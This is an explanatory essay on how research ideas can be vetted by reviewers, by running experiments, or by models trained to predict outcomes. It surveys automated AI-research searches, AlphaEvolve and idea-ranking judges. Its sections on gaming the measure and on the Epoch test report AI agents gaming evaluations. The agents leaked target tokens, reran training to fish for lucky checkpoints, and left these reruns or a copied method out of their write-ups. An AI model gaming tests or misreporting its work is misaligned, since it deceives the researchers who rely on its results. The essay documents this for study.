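Asking people to judge an idea is much cheaper than carrying it out. In Si and colleagues' experiment, a review took an average of 52 minutes and cost $50. Carrying out an idea took about 103 hours at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or roughly $2,660 before computing costs, which would pay for 53 reviews. At that price, even a weak filter can be worth using, provided that it is used to remove hopeless ideas and not to choose between plausible ones.

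Filtering by preference also works where no experiment can test the ideas. Luo and colleagues discuss people searching for a wedding dress, who learn what they want by looking at many options. No experiment could show that a bride has chosen the wrong dress, because her own preference is the standard of success. Filtering fails in such cases when it replaces her preference with the majority's, as when a model trained on pooled ratings recommends the same dress to everyone.

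People also reasonably want different answers to many questions about values. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism. The models gradually lost the ability to give the other side's answer even when instructed to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer it was. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of this ability and left the models' default answers mostly unchanged. Developers can apparently give a model default values without making it useless to people who don't share them.

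Preference training is meant to narrow a model's outputs somewhat. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should know about but should not assert in half of its answers about it. Dierking and colleagues likewise note that developers want models to behave well reliably and misbehave rarely.

Experiments can't take over this role, because they show what an idea does, not whether it is worth doing. A trial might establish that a policy lowers inflation by one point and puts 50,000 people out of work, but someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable. A reviewer can also reject a medical experiment because it would harm the participants, even if it would have worked, and has to do so before anyone runs it.

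## Vetting ideas by carrying them out

Expert reviewers predicted poorly which research ideas would succeed, but finding this out meant carrying out each idea, which took about 103 hours of work. Computers can now carry out some kinds of idea in under an hour, so it is practical to vet those ideas by their outcomes instead of by how promising they sound.

Suppose the aim is to make a small language model train faster. Vetting then works as follows:

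1. Fix the problem, a baseline to beat and a measure of success, such as training time. Keep the code that takes the measurement where the system generating the ideas can't change it.
2. Have a language model propose a batch of ideas, such as a new schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.
3. Turn each idea into a working program. In other fields, this step may be a laboratory experiment.
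4. Run the program and record the result.
5. Feed the results back, either by including them in the prompt for the next batch or by training the model on them.

### A search guided by results

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system of this kind for two problems. The first was to shorten the time a model with 124 million parameters needs to reach a set accuracy at predicting unseen text. The second was to improve a reinforcement learning method that teaches a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve maths problems. They measured this improvement by the share of held-out problems the model solved within a fixed training time.

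A language model wrote the ideas in English, and the same model usually turned them into code. For each idea, it wrote ten sets of changes to the baseline program, made up to two revisions to any set that didn't fit, and submitted the first that did. The system then ran the altered programs in parallel.

After the first batch, each new batch had two parts, one to exploit what had worked and one to explore. For the first part, the prompt listed earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline, with instructions to propose variants that combined their strengths. For the second, it listed a random sample of all earlier ideas, with instructions to propose completely different ones. On the first problem, each batch contained 80 ideas. The second batch was split evenly between variants and new ideas, and the share of variants rose in later batches.

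Within ten rounds, the search had produced these results:

| | Maths problems solved | Training time to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human solution | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The best human score on maths came from a student on a Stanford course that set the same problem as an assignment. The human record for training time came from a public competition, the nanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors build on each other's programs. They have set 77 records since May 2024, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, so it isn't surprising that a ten-round search fell far short.

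GPT-5's best idea was significantly better when its prompt included earlier results than when it generated the same number of ideas without them. But GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet soon stopped improving, and only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas over more rounds.

The winning idea on maths came from Sonnet, which switched to a simpler training formula and carefully tuned the settings. A reviewer might well have preferred a more exciting proposal, which was to work out which tokens had contributed most to correct answers and strengthen their influence on training, but it scored 45.2%, below the baseline.

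### Why training on results narrowed the ideas

A search changes only the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which updates the parameters, on the open model Qwen3-30B. On maths, the reward for an idea was the accuracy it achieved. On the training-time problem, the reward was 1 divided by the loss, which is the average surprisal on unseen text after 25 minutes of training. An idea whose code failed earned zero.

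The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on maths and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the training-time problem, but the best idea in each round did not clearly improve. On the training-time problem, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 in the last. One replaced a standard component with a similar one, and the other averaged the model's parameters over several points in training.

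Giving failed code a score of zero probably explains much of this. An idea's expected reward is the probability that its code runs multiplied by its score when it does. Suppose the code for an easy idea runs 95% of the time and scores 0.50 when it does, while the code for an ambitious idea runs 30% of the time and scores 0.69. Their expected rewards are about 0.48 and 0.21, so training favours the easy idea even though the ambitious one is better.

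The reward for the training-time problem, which was 1 divided by the loss, made this worse. The baseline's loss of 3.255 gives a reward of 0.307, and the best idea from the earlier search, with a loss of 3.141, gives 0.318. A major improvement therefore adds only 0.011, whereas code that runs at all usually gets about 0.3. Nearly all of the rise in the average reward must have come from fewer crashes and fewer disastrous changes.

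Si and colleagues also found that the model's reasoning became shorter during training, and that ideas produced after long reasoning were less likely to run. They tried rewarding length, which kept the reasoning long, and penalizing ideas that resembled the previous round's, which kept the ideas varied. They also tried adding earlier results to the prompt. None of the three changes clearly improved the results, but they stopped these experiments early, so better versions might still work.

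Vetting ideas by their outcomes can therefore narrow their range too. The formula for the best solution in preference training holds for any reward, including one based on results. Raters favour familiar ideas, and this reward favoured easy ones. In both cases training raises the average, which is the wrong target for discovery because one breakthrough and 127 failures are usually worth more than 128 safe improvements.

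This also complicates the argument that developers can ground a model by using results to select its internal states. Under the information-plus-selection standard, training should preserve states with information about which ideas work, but here it may mostly have preserved states with information about which code runs.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, does not change the language model's parameters and deliberately keeps a varied set of solutions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Suppose a user wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles and no loops of four. The user supplies an evaluator, a program that counts the links and subtracts a penalty for forbidden shapes. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, scores them with the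 evaluator and gives some of the better ones to a language model, which writes altered versions.

Most of these programs search for a network instead of constructing one directly. Each gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find a better network than any found so far. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions to most of the problems and improved on several, though on some it fell short of earlier results. It works best when the score rises smoothly as a solution gets better, because the system can then detect small improvements.

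*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two techniques for keeping the programs varied. One lets several populations evolve mostly separately. The other, MAP-Elites, groups programs by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best in each group. A short program with a mediocre score can then survive alongside a long one with a better score, and may later lead to something better than either. Georgiev and colleagues also found that using only strong language models sometimes gave worse results than occasionally mixing in a cheaper one. They suggest that the weaker model added useful variety.

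A good score on particular cases does not prove a general claim. For one problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a construction that seemed to work in general. Deep Think then proved that it did, and AlphaProof wrote the proof in Lean.

Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve to schedule work in data centres, simplify circuits and train language models more efficiently. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often lack evaluators this clear and easy to run.

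### Testing proposals at the laboratory bench

In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used a similar loop to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Its system, Robin, searched the literature, proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the results and proposed further experiments. This led to ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which increased the cells' uptake of debris.

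The cells' response doesn't depend on how plausible the proposal sounded, so measuring it is a real test of the idea. But this tests only what ripasudil does to cells, and only a clinical trial could show whether the drug protects anyone's sight. AlphaEvolve can score a network directly on the property the user wants, whereas biologists usually have to start with a substitute for that property.

### Inventing a method from scratch

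In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could match a recent human invention they had not seen. The invention was SDPO, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong baseline and asked each to develop a new method that beat it, with 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access.

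On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Newer models had probably learned about SDPO in training but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but it did not mention this in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Coming up with the idea is therefore only part of the difficulty. However, the test covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have.

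In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents even more freedom. They took research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and further money for experiments. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that the data a model receives has changed since its training. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

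The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computing environments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they discarded the most ambitious hypotheses after testing them on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several ways of detecting changed data from a model's internals, found that none worked, and concluded that nothing inside the model would help, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

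These agents had plenty of feedback from experiments, but they had designed the experiments themselves. Carrying out an idea vets it only as well as the experiment tests it, and the agents were worst at judging whether an experiment was good enough. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human experts did. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

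The study covered only two questions, so it can't show how often agents fail. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues chose these graders because ordinary peer review is inconsistent. When one conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. The problems were also easy to see, since both papers exceeded the page limit. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, it had much the same problems, although it spent its money in just over two days instead of leaving it unused.

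### Improving a fixed score

Agents do much better when somebody else has designed a good test. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI developer Prime Intellect, covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The human record at the time was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 53.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9%.

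Fable 5 came close to the human record in the speedrun but achieved no improvement in Epoch's test. The speedrun rewards many small improvements, which an agent can find one by one and combine, while Epoch asked for a single new method. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning programs combined techniques similar to ones in the literature.

An earlier experiment supports this explanation. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and reached 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990. But when the company required every idea to pass a novelty check, the agents could not beat the baseline. Carrying out ideas is evidently a good way to choose among combinations of known techniques. It is less clear whether it can lead models to new techniques, and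 the answer may change quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models' research abilities are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

### Gaming the measure

A system can improve its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. This happened several times while Si and colleagues were developing their system. Some ideas changed the attention mechanism of the model being trained in a way that leaked information about the tokens it was supposed to predict. A model that already has access to the word "barked" can give it a high probability after "The dog" without having learned to predict it.

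The loss then falls even though the model is no better at prediction. A good check is to measure the same thing in a way that makes the trick impossible. Si and colleagues had the trained model predict one token at a time, without access to later tokens. They also fixed the evaluation settings and, for the maths problem, kept the evaluation code in a file that the system could not alter.

Models can also game a test by exploiting chance. In Epoch's test, both models reran nearly identical training programs so that luck would eventually make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Epoch discovered this by examining records of the models' work, and anyone who relies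 on such results would have to do the same.

More capable models are not necessarily more honest about this. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models competed to train an image classifier as fast as possible, and Fable 5 was both the fastest and the worst at gaming the rules. But Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming in their agents' records. Prime Intellect, which had tightened its rules in response to earlier abuses, then found none in hundreds of reports from an automated monitor. The amount of gaming seems to depend heavily on what loopholes the rules leave.

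### Blaming the idea for a faulty test

A good idea can fail because someone implemented it badly. Code for Sonnet's ideas on the maths problem ran 84% of the time when Sonnet wrote it, but only 42% when GPT-5 did. The ideas came from Sonnet both times, so the programming must have caused a large part of the failures.

Code that runs but tests the wrong thing is harder to detect. One of Sonnet's ideas was to reward a model for giving varied answers to the same problem, which Si and colleagues note resembles a recently published method. It scored 19.2%, far below the baseline. Sonnet's specification gave the bonus to wrong answers as well as right ones, which could easily encourage nonsense. The result is evidence against that version, but only weak evidence about rewarding variety in general.

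In Prime Intellect's experiments, weaker models often concluded that an idea was bad because their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of errors in its own code. A test can be unfair even when the code is correct. Agents in the earlier experiment sometimes tested a new training method without first adjusting the learning rate, although the best rate for one method may be wrong for another.

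A score far below the baseline is a reason to examine the code before rejecting the idea. Having a second model implement the idea independently also helps. The strongest models in the speedrun retried rejected ideas after changing other parts of the program, and some of those ideas then worked. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together, and discarding every failed change would have ruled out finding them.

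### Noise

Training the same model twice gives slightly different losses, because the program starts from random parameters. If an agent tests many ideas, some will therefore look better by luck. An agent that tries 700 useless changes and accepts any result that chance alone would produce one time in 20 will accept about 35 of them. If the threshold is one in 1,000, it will probably accept one or none.

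Prime Intellect set its threshold at about that level. The official target was a loss of 3.28, but to claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random starting points and reach an average loss of 3.27859 or lower. Fixing the number of runs and the starting points also stopped agents from repeating a test until they got lucky.

Running every idea eight times takes a lot of resources, so the better agents tried an idea once, repeated borderline results three times and used eight runs only for serious candidates. Many also measured the noise themselves instead of relying on the estimate they were given, which was slightly too large. The best performers were more likely to do this.

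Another check is to combine the apparent improvements, since gains that came from luck would not add up. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a training program, and about 20 seemed to help. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, those 20 together made training about 11% faster.

### Slow and unsafe tests

Vetting ideas by their outcomes takes many attempts. The search on the training-time problem tested 800 ideas, each for 25 minutes on eight processors, for a total of up to about 2,700 processor-hours. Reinforcement learning on the same problem involved testing almost 9,000 ideas and used up to about 29,000 processor-hours. A clinical trial can take years, so no one could run a similar search with patients.

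The number of attempts matters because systems improve through feedback. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) reports about 38,000 hours of agents' work on 134 tasks. Average performance followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of the time agents spent interacting with the environment. Past the middle of the curve, each doubling of that time improves performance less than the one before. An agent that had to wait a month for each result would probably never get enough feedback to improve much.

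Smaller tests are faster, but their results may not carry over. Si and colleagues warn that their best ideas might not help larger models or work on other data. Some tests are also too dangerous to run. A government can't try 800 monetary policies to find which one controls inflation, and an engineer shouldn't test a new way of running a power grid by connecting it to a city.

### Who chooses the measure

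People's preferences still matter when someone has to decide what counts as success. Prime Intellect's contest counts training steps, so a change that halves the number of steps but triples the time per step would be a great improvement there and a failure in a contest that counts minutes. Sol's score in Epoch's test fell from 35% to 15% partly for this reason. No experiment can determine whether steps or minutes matter more, because that depends on what someone wants from the result.

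Turning a goal into a measure can also be the hardest part of the work. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem for AlphaEvolve within a few hours, but found that the choice of evaluator strongly affected the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often noticed a missing requirement only when the system produced something they did not want.

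For some questions, nobody can write an adequate measure in advance. Kirgis and colleagues had to ask experts whether the agents' papers were good, because no program could score an answer to a question about personas. Si and colleagues suggest adding novelty and interest to the reward, which they acknowledge are more subjective. A reward model for interesting ideas would have to learn from people's judgments and could bring back the bias towards the familiar.

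Choosing a measure in advance still has an advantage over judging each idea separately, because people commit to a definition of success before a persuasive proposal can influence them. But one mistake in the measure affects every idea it scores. Si and colleagues gave failed code a score of zero, which unintentionally favoured easy ideas in almost 9,000 experiments.

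## Vetting ideas before they are tried

When tests are too slow or expensive to run on every idea, a person or a model has to choose which ideas to test. Expert reviewers chose poorly in the study by Si and colleagues. A model might do better if it learned from experimental results instead of reviewers' preferences.

### What an imperfect judge is worth

Suppose 10 out of 100 ideas would work. A judge passes 8 of those 10, along with 27 of the 90 that would fail. Testing the 35 ideas that passed finds 8 successes, so each success takes about 4.4 tests, compared with an average of 10 if ideas were chosen at random.

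The judge also rejects two good ideas, but it saves 65 tests. If the judge's own cost is negligible, it is worth using as long as a success is worth less than the cost of 32.5 tests. That is about $86,000 in Si and colleagues' study, where carrying out an idea cost roughly $2,660. If a success is worth more, testing everything is better. But if the budget covers only 35 tests, using the judge is better whatever a success is worth.

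Testing corrects only one of the judge's two kinds of mistake. The 27 bad ideas it passed will fail, and developers can train it on those failures. But nobody tests the 65 ideas it rejected, so nobody finds out that two of them work. A judge that is biased against unfamiliar ideas could therefore keep that bias indefinitely. Developers can look for this bias by testing some rejected ideas at random. But only about one in 32 would work here, so a small sample would probably miss the bias.

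### Learning from experimental results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of two research ideas works better. They collected pairs of ideas that the same AI conference paper had compared, such as two methods for getting around a chatbot's safety rules. The winner was the idea that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, and people checked the test pairs against the papers. Each test pair included at least one idea published after June 2024, when the training data of the underlying model, GPT-4.1, ended.

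The system searches for earlier papers on related ideas and summarises them, and then a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 picks the winner from each pair of ideas. The model picks twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. The system scored 77%, while GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored about 52% with the same search. A model that guessed independently each time would get both answers right on only 25% of pairs, though Wen and colleagues compare the 52% score to random guessing.

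The system does not seem to rely on a simple cue in the descriptions. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5 on the same pairs raised its score only from 45% to 54%. Wen and colleagues also had a language model propose features that might mislead the system, such as mathematical sophistication, and tested 289 of them. Average accuracy was 81.3% when the feature favoured the better idea and 68.5% when it favoured the worse one. These features therefore influence the system, but it usually picks the better idea even when they favour the other.

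To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs about language models. The majority of the five was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the size of the system's advantage is uncertain. The best expert on each topic, identified afterwards, was right 60% of the time.

The most important test used unpublished ideas from the same line of research as Si and colleagues' study. Researchers had already tried these ideas, and the system had to predict whether each one beat its baseline. It was right on 21 of 33, or 63.6%. Coin flips would do at least that well about 8% of the time. How impressive the score is also depends on how many ideas failed. If 60% did, always choosing the baseline would score 60%. The result is encouraging, but the test is too small to establish that the system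 can judge new ideas.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, asked whether much smaller models could learn the same skill. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, mostly for training, and fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. It scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. As before, a model had to answer correctly with the pair in both orders.

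However, the training and test ideas came from the same years and often the same leaderboards, so the model may have learned which techniques were winning at the time. On recent pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecules' properties, its score fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, the best of the small models scored 67.5%, about ten points below the original system.

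That version had learned to write out reasons before answering, and it also did best on the pairs from other fields. But its reasons became shorter during training and were often just a superficial claim, such as one idea being more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. A judge's stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of what its predictions depend on.

### Learning from citations

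A model can also learn to judge ideas from how researchers received them. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and year, and trained models to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Their best model, with 30 billion parameters, was right on 82.7% of test pairs and on 83.1% of pairs published after the period its training pairs covered.

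Without further training, the model also predicted which of two conference submissions got higher scores from reviewers (88.5%) and which of two papers got more attention online (86.3%). Tong and colleagues see this as a sign of general scientific judgment. But citations, review scores and online attention all measure how people received a paper, so these results are better evidence that the model learned what people like.

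Citations depend partly on whether an idea works, because researchers build on methods that help them. But Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, point out that citations reflect author visibility and the prestige of journals and conferences more than the quality of the research. Tong and colleagues partly address this problem by testing their model on pairs of papers linked to the same academic. Training still improved accuracy on those pairs, so the model had learned more than which academics are famous.

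Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge as the reward for training another model to propose ideas. Three other language models compared its proposals with those it made before training, and by majority vote preferred the new ones 81.5% of the time. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the proposals. The experiment shows that training on a learned taste produces ideas that other models rate highly, but one would expect the same result if the ideas had only become more appealing.

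Wen and colleagues' system and the citation model both learned from pairs with one winner. By the information-plus-selection standard, their internal states could still differ in content, because training on experimental results selects for states that help predict what works, while training on citations selects for those that help predict what people will cite.

Research taste can also be measured by results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight problems in AI research while a separate agent wrote all the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each problem (error range 1.15 to 4.37). But the models saw the result of each experiment before designing the next, so the study doesn't measure how well they can judge ideas without testing them.

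### How well current models predict results

Recent general-purpose models can predict some results without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight past data science competitions, including one on identifying dog breeds from photographs. Five models then predicted the score after each change. Opus 5.5 was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or harm, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in results (R² = 0.49).

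Under a simple statistical model with normally distributed results, the top-ranked idea improves on the average idea by √R² times as much as the best idea does, on average. Opus 5.5 has an R² of 0.49, which gives 70% of the best idea's gain. Accuracy varied between tasks, from an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments to 0.39 for dog breeds. All five models underestimated large effects, which is a drawback when looking for a breakthrough. The models did not favour their own ideas.

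When a language model ranks untried ideas, records of past experiments help more than using a better model. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on ranking 160 untried changes to the training of a small language model. With 320 earlier results in the prompt, the worst model's ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the true ranking, compared with 0.62 for the best model without them. Giving one model the most time to reason instead of the least raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records raised it to 0.89.

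Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured what such a judge adds to a real search. At each step, their agent wrote 15 candidate programs but fully ran only one:

| How the agent chose the program to run | Final score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A language model's judgment | 0.711 |
| The same, after small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Running all 15 and keeping the best | 0.748 |

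Judgment alone achieved about 42% of the possible improvement, and adding pilot experiments raised this to 70%, so small tests can make up for some of what a judge doesn't know.

Prediction is much harder in other sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered 14% to 26% correctly and human experts about 20%. The experts knew which of their predictions to trust, since their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. The models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now about a year old, so newer ones may do better.

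If a model's confidence is lower when its predictions are likely to be wrong, low-confidence cases can be left to a real test. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on about 497,000 programs and the results of running them. The model predicts a new program's error messages and scores, and the program is actually run if the model's confidence is low or the predicted score would be a new best. The predicted output was right for 77.9% of new programs, and accuracy was higher when confidence was higher. But these programs were for the same 17 tasks as the training programs, so the result doesn't show that the model's confidence would be a good guide to its accuracy on an unfamiliar task.

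### What a model generates and what it endorses

Developers can also ask a model to check its own ideas. This can be useful because models often generate answers that they judge incorrect when asked, and endorse answers that they almost never generate. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* that some of this mismatch is harmless. For example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same thing, but a model should say the first more often because people do.

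Let V(y) be the probability the model gives to an answer y being correct. Let G(y) be the probability of generating y when asked for a correct answer, and W(y) the probability of generating it when asked for a wrong one. For an ideally consistent model,

G(y) = V(y) × a and W(y) = (1 − V(y)) × b,

where a is how readily the model gives y when it takes y to be correct, and b is how readily it gives y as a wrong answer when it takes y to be wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues assume that a and b are about equal because both depend mainly on how common the answer is. Dividing the two equations then gives

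V(y) / (1 − V(y)) ≈ G(y) / W(y).

Here are some invented figures for a request to name a noble gas:

| Answer | Asked for a noble gas | Asked for a wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.40 | 0.01 | 40 |
| Oganesson | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | 40 |
| Hydrogen | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.1 |

The model is 50 times as likely to generate hydrogen, a wrong answer, as oganesson, a right one. The ratios correct this and give helium and oganesson the same score. A model may likewise rarely propose good research ideas that are unfamiliar, but asking it to check ideas could identify some of them.

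Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to make their corrected generation scores agree with their own judgments. On Python problems, the correlation between the two rose from 0.22 to 0.76 for a version of Gemma 4. The chance that a correct program outscored an incorrect one rose from 73% to 94%. The training included programs labelled as correct or incorrect, and training on those labels alone raised this chance to 84.5%.

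Greater agreement can come with lower accuracy. On a test of following instructions, one version of the training raised the correlation for Qwen 3.5 from 0.22 to 0.45, but the chance of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one fell from 69% to 66%. Rodriguez and colleagues could detect this only because they had labelled the answers separately, mostly by running tests on programs and applying fixed rules.

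A model's answers and its judgments of them come from the same parameters and training text. If the false claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon appears often in that text, the model could generate the claim and then judge it true. Disagreement between an answer and the judgment of it is more informative than agreement, because one of the two must be wrong.

Agreement between different models has a similar weakness. Trehan and Chopra asked eight models to choose between a next step that a paper's authors had recommended and one taken from a similar paper. On 24 of 80 pairs, at least four models consistently preferred the step from the similar paper. The authors may have chosen badly in some of these cases, but the models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

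### Whether the model or only the check needs grounding

One could argue that only the test of an idea, not its source, needs contact with the world. A drug that protects patients' sight does so whether a pharmacologist proposed it or someone picked it at random. The proof checker Lean accepts a valid proof from any source. Evolution produced eyes from mutations that carried no information about light, because animals that saw better left more offspring. On this view, developers should work on better tests and not worry about what a model's tokens refer to.

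A check on an idea has to test it against the thing the idea is about. A vote by three other language models on a proposal doesn't do this, because they have no more contact with the experiment than the model that wrote it.

The argument also assumes that enough tests can be run. Blind guessing takes ten tests on average to find a success if one idea in ten works, but a million if only one in a million does. Evolution could run that many tests, and so can AlphaEvolve on some problems. A medical researcher can't, so most ideas will never reach a trial and will be evaluated only by the judge.

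A judge can rely on similar ideas that worked before when the situation is familiar, but similarity can mislead in a new one. Wang and colleagues give the example of a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a network's parameters. Similar changes had mostly helped in records from four training programs, so a statistical method that averages the most similar past results predicted that the variant would improve a fifth program, Nanochat, by 0.018 on the study's measure. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, without any of the records, predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

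To get this right without relying on luck or memory, a model needs internal states that represent what Nanochat already contains and how the change would interact with it. A single case can't show that Opus 5 has such states, since its training text may have described similar experiments. But the case does show what a model needs to judge an idea unaided when past successes are misleading.

Each argument holds for a different decision. If an idea is tested before it is accepted, only the test needs to be grounded. But when a judge rejects an idea untested, no other part of the process is in contact with the world, so the judge's own states must track how things behave. Under the information-plus-selection standard, a judge that has learned from records of experiments can meet this requirement without a body.

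### An experiment to separate the two

Researchers could test whether a judge tracks how things behave or only which ideas have a good reputation. They would write pairs of training programs that differ in one fact, chosen so that the same change helps one program and harms the other. The programs would be new, so that no published text could reveal the results. They would run every change in both programs, including the changes the judge rejects.

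Two judges would start as copies of the same model and train on the same ideas. One would learn which ideas did better in experiments, and the other which ideas people cited more. Each would record its predictions before the programs ran. *ANTE* (2026) similarly trains coding agents by having them predict whether a check will pass before they run it.

A judge that gives the same answer for both programs in a pair is right about exactly one of them, so it scores 50% however much of the literature it has learned. It can do better only if its answer depends on the fact that differs between them. The researchers could then edit the internal state that represents this fact, as was done with Othello-GPT, and check whether the prediction reverses.

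Finally, each judge would choose which ideas to test in its own search, and a third search would choose at random. The researchers would vary the number of tests from a handful to enough for every idea. When every idea can be tested, all three searches must find the same best one, whatever the judges' states are about, so the informative case is a small number of tests on unfamiliar programs. If the judge trained on results finds no more successes in that case than the other two searches, grounding the check is enough for this kind of work. If its advantage grows as tests become scarcer, what the model's own states track also matters.
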